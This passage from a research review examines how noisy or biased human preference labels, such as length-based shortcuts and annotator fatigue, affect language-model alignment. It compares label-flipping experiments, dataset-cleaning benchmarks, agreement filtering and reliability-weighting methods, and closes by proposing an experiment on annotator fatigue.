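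| Labels flipped | Standard method, random flips | Standard method, length-based flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, length-based flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered the standard method's score by one point, while flipping 10% by length removed nearly all of its advantage over guessing. Some individual figures are rough, since the standard method scored better with 20% of labels flipped by length than with 10%. But length-based flips did more damage than random ones at every rate and with both methods. Length is an easy pattern for a model to learn, which may explain why flipping so few labels did so much damage. The length-based flips favoured short responses, and a bias towards long ones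 might not do the same damage.

Cho and colleagues' method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the model could easily reverse. It was more robust, but its score still fell from 66.8% to 58.3% when 20% of labels were flipped based on length.

These results qualify an influential earlier conclusion that the rate of errors matters rather than their type. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's choices as the truth and added three kinds of error: random flips, errors that were more common on close pairs, and errors that imitated a judge whose scores were slightly off. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. None consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shortcuts that annotators share.

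Their estimates are more useful for random errors. Each additional ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. In the earlier example of an eight-hour day, accuracy was 75% for five hours and 70% for the last three, so the error rate for the whole day is about 27% instead of 25%. By these estimates, that increase would lower the win rate by less than two points. Random mistakes on that scale would be hard to notice in a finished model. The same number of mistakes could matter much more if they favoured longer responses.

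### Changing how people label instead of the labels

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, took a more realistic approach, changing how people worked and then training models on their labels. The labels appear to come from the experiment Beck and colleagues used to study order effects, where people were randomly assigned to five versions of the task and judged the same tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues trained BERT models on three-quarters of the tweets and tested them on the rest, against the combined labels from all five versions.

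| Version | Tweets labelled offensive | Tweets labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Separate screens, offensive first for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
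| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The accuracy figures give equal weight to tweets with and without the label. Putting both questions on one screen produced the fewest labels of either type and the least accurate model for offensive language. A project might choose that layout because it takes fewer clicks.

The last two versions provide the best clue about fatigue, because annotators answered one question for up to 50 tweets and then went through the same tweets again for the other. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when the offensive-language question came first, but 54.4% when it came second. Models also did worse when tested on the offensive-language labels collected second, and Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason.

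Kern and colleagues found that training on labels from annotators' second pass through the tweets barely changed model accuracy. For offensive language, accuracy was 79.4% with first-pass labels and 79.7% with second-pass labels. For hate speech, it was 70.1% and 69.6%. However, the model trained on second-pass hate speech labels needed more data to reach acceptable accuracy, possibly because those labels were noisier. The study didn't measure tiredness, so differences between the passes could also come from annotators applying a different standard the second time or skimming tweets they had already read.

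### Cleaning a dataset afterwards

A project can try to find and remove bad labels after collecting them. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways of doing this on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score its responses. These are the average scores for four of the methods:

| Method | Anthropic's 2022 data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
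|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing suspect labels usually worked better than reversing them. When Yeh and Li examined 50 rejected pairs from HelpSteer2, many had vague prompts or were simple greetings, so neither response was clearly better. By the threshold from the discussion of session caps, if the other labels are 75% accurate, removal is best when between 37.5% and 62.5% of the suspect labels are wrong. Reversing them helps only above that range, and keeping them helps only below it.

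Cleaning can also make data worse. Eight of the 13 methods raised the average score on Anthropic's data, but only five did so on HelpSteer2, which its creators had already filtered heavily.

The benchmark may overrate methods that use reward models, because another reward model scores the results and may score responses similarly. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each model trained on cleaned data with the original model, but they counted ties as successes. If two equally good models tied on 30% of prompts, either would "win or tie" 65% of the time, so a score of 65% wouldn't show an improvement. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without knowing the correct label for each pair, they can't measure how many good labels a method removes.

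### What filtering by agreement removes

Many projects drop labels on which annotators disagree, and HelpSteer2 is a well-documented example. Three people rated each response on a five-point scale, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The researchers later dropped about another 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were still too far apart. In total, they and the vendor excluded about half of the annotations.

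Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and these checks, and to 0.79 after the final filter. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filter keeps the three of five ratings that agree most. If five people each tossed a coin, at least three would always match, so the same filter would produce perfect agreement by chance. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but a higher kappa after such a filter is still poor evidence of more careful work.

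Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked at why people disagree. They used eight reward models to sort Anthropic's 2022 data by how many agreed with the original label, then had three annotators judge 160 of the pairs again and explain their choices. When all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to a simple mistake. In groups where the new annotators often disagreed with one another, the explanations were very different:

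| Reason for disagreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds for what counts as good enough | 37% |
| Different criteria | 29% |
| A question that depends on personal taste | 28% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% |
| A mistake | 2% |

The sample was small and the researchers classified the reasons themselves, but the results suggest that filtering out disagreement may remove far more differences of opinion than mistakes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that ratings can differ because of personal preferences, so they chose a lenient final threshold. Removing inconsistent annotators from the harm-rating data similarly risked removing differences of opinion, because those annotators were also more permissive.

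Agreement filters can also reinforce a shortcut that careless annotators share. In the example with the better but shorter response, suppose a project keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree. If careless annotators choose at random, the filter raises the share of labels for the better response from 58% to 72%. If they pick the longer response, the filter lowers that share from 48% to 44%, because it discards pairs on which careful annotators disagreed with them.

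The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness ratings fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in its successor, HelpSteer2, and the researchers conclude that long answers influenced annotators less. But HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger models and were three times as long on average, so the filter may not explain the drop.

Discarding half the annotations doubles the cost of each one that remains. If the original labels are 75% accurate, the remaining half must be at least 85% accurate to be worth as much as the full set, by the (2p − 1)² rule, where p is accuracy. A project with the same budget could instead pay annotators to spend twice as long on each judgment. Slower work could lead annotators to rely less on shortcuts they share, which filtering by agreement can't detect.

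### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Weighting labels avoids an all-or-nothing decision. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each annotator is and what the right answer to each comparison probably is. They begin with a guess at the right answers, calculate how often each annotator matches them, revise the answers to give reliable annotators more say, and repeat until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree then count for more in training:

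weight = ½ × [tanh(s/λ) + 1]

Here s measures agreement, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and λ controls how sharply the weight rises. With λ = 0.5 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.98, a 4–1 vote 0.75 and a 3–2 vote 0.53. Since s is never negative, the weight never falls below 0.5, so this formula alone can't remove a worthless label.

Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training, but their method infers each annotator's reliability from agreement with the others. If two of three annotators always pick the longer response while the third reads the answers, the two will agree on every pair, and the method would tend to rate them as reliable and give the third less weight.

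*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w, the probability that the label reflects the true preference. A label counts fully at a weight of 1, has no effect at ½, and counts increasingly in reverse below ½. Separate weights for every label would allow almost any explanation to fit the data, so the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable. If a shortcut affects most labels of a certain type, the correct labels will look like the exceptions.

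The noise correction in *Unbiased Alignment* has a similar weakness. It works backwards from the formula for random mistakes:

estimated true preference = (observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the shortcut lowers the shorter response's share of labels from a true 60% to 48%, assuming an error rate of 20% moves the estimate further from the truth, to 47%, and assuming 40% moves it to 40%. Cho and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since Dr. DPO, a different method for handling noise, fell below chance when labels were flipped based on length.

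The correction can also erase real differences of opinion. It assumes that one response in each pair is better for everyone, and Wang and colleagues recommend setting the assumed error rate high enough to cover any likely noise. If 60% of people really prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, an assumed error rate of 40% turns that split into a certain preference. This may be reasonable for factual questions, but it makes no sense for questions of taste.

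None of these methods can distinguish a shortcut from a real preference using the choices alone. If 52% of labels favour the longer response, the annotators may prefer longer responses or may be hurrying. Finding out which requires other evidence, such as gold items in which the shorter response is right, or records of when each annotator made each choice.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how tired or hurried annotators were and then trained a model on their labels. Kern and colleagues come closest, but they offer fatigue only as a possible explanation. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a time limit, but their judgments were used to evaluate models, not to train them. The rater state shift hypothesis, which links annotators' strain to a chatbot's emotional style, has not been tested.

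Researchers could have annotators judge the same pairs of responses under randomly assigned conditions, such as three or 15 minutes per pair, or the first or last hour of a shift. They would then train identical reward models on each set of labels and test them on new pairs in which the longer response is worse. They would need to repeat the training several times, because scores can differ by a few points between runs.

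Checking the labels before training a model would be an easier way to find a bias that tired annotators share. Suppose rested annotators choose the longer response 50% of the time and tired ones 55%. About 1,560 independent labels from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.
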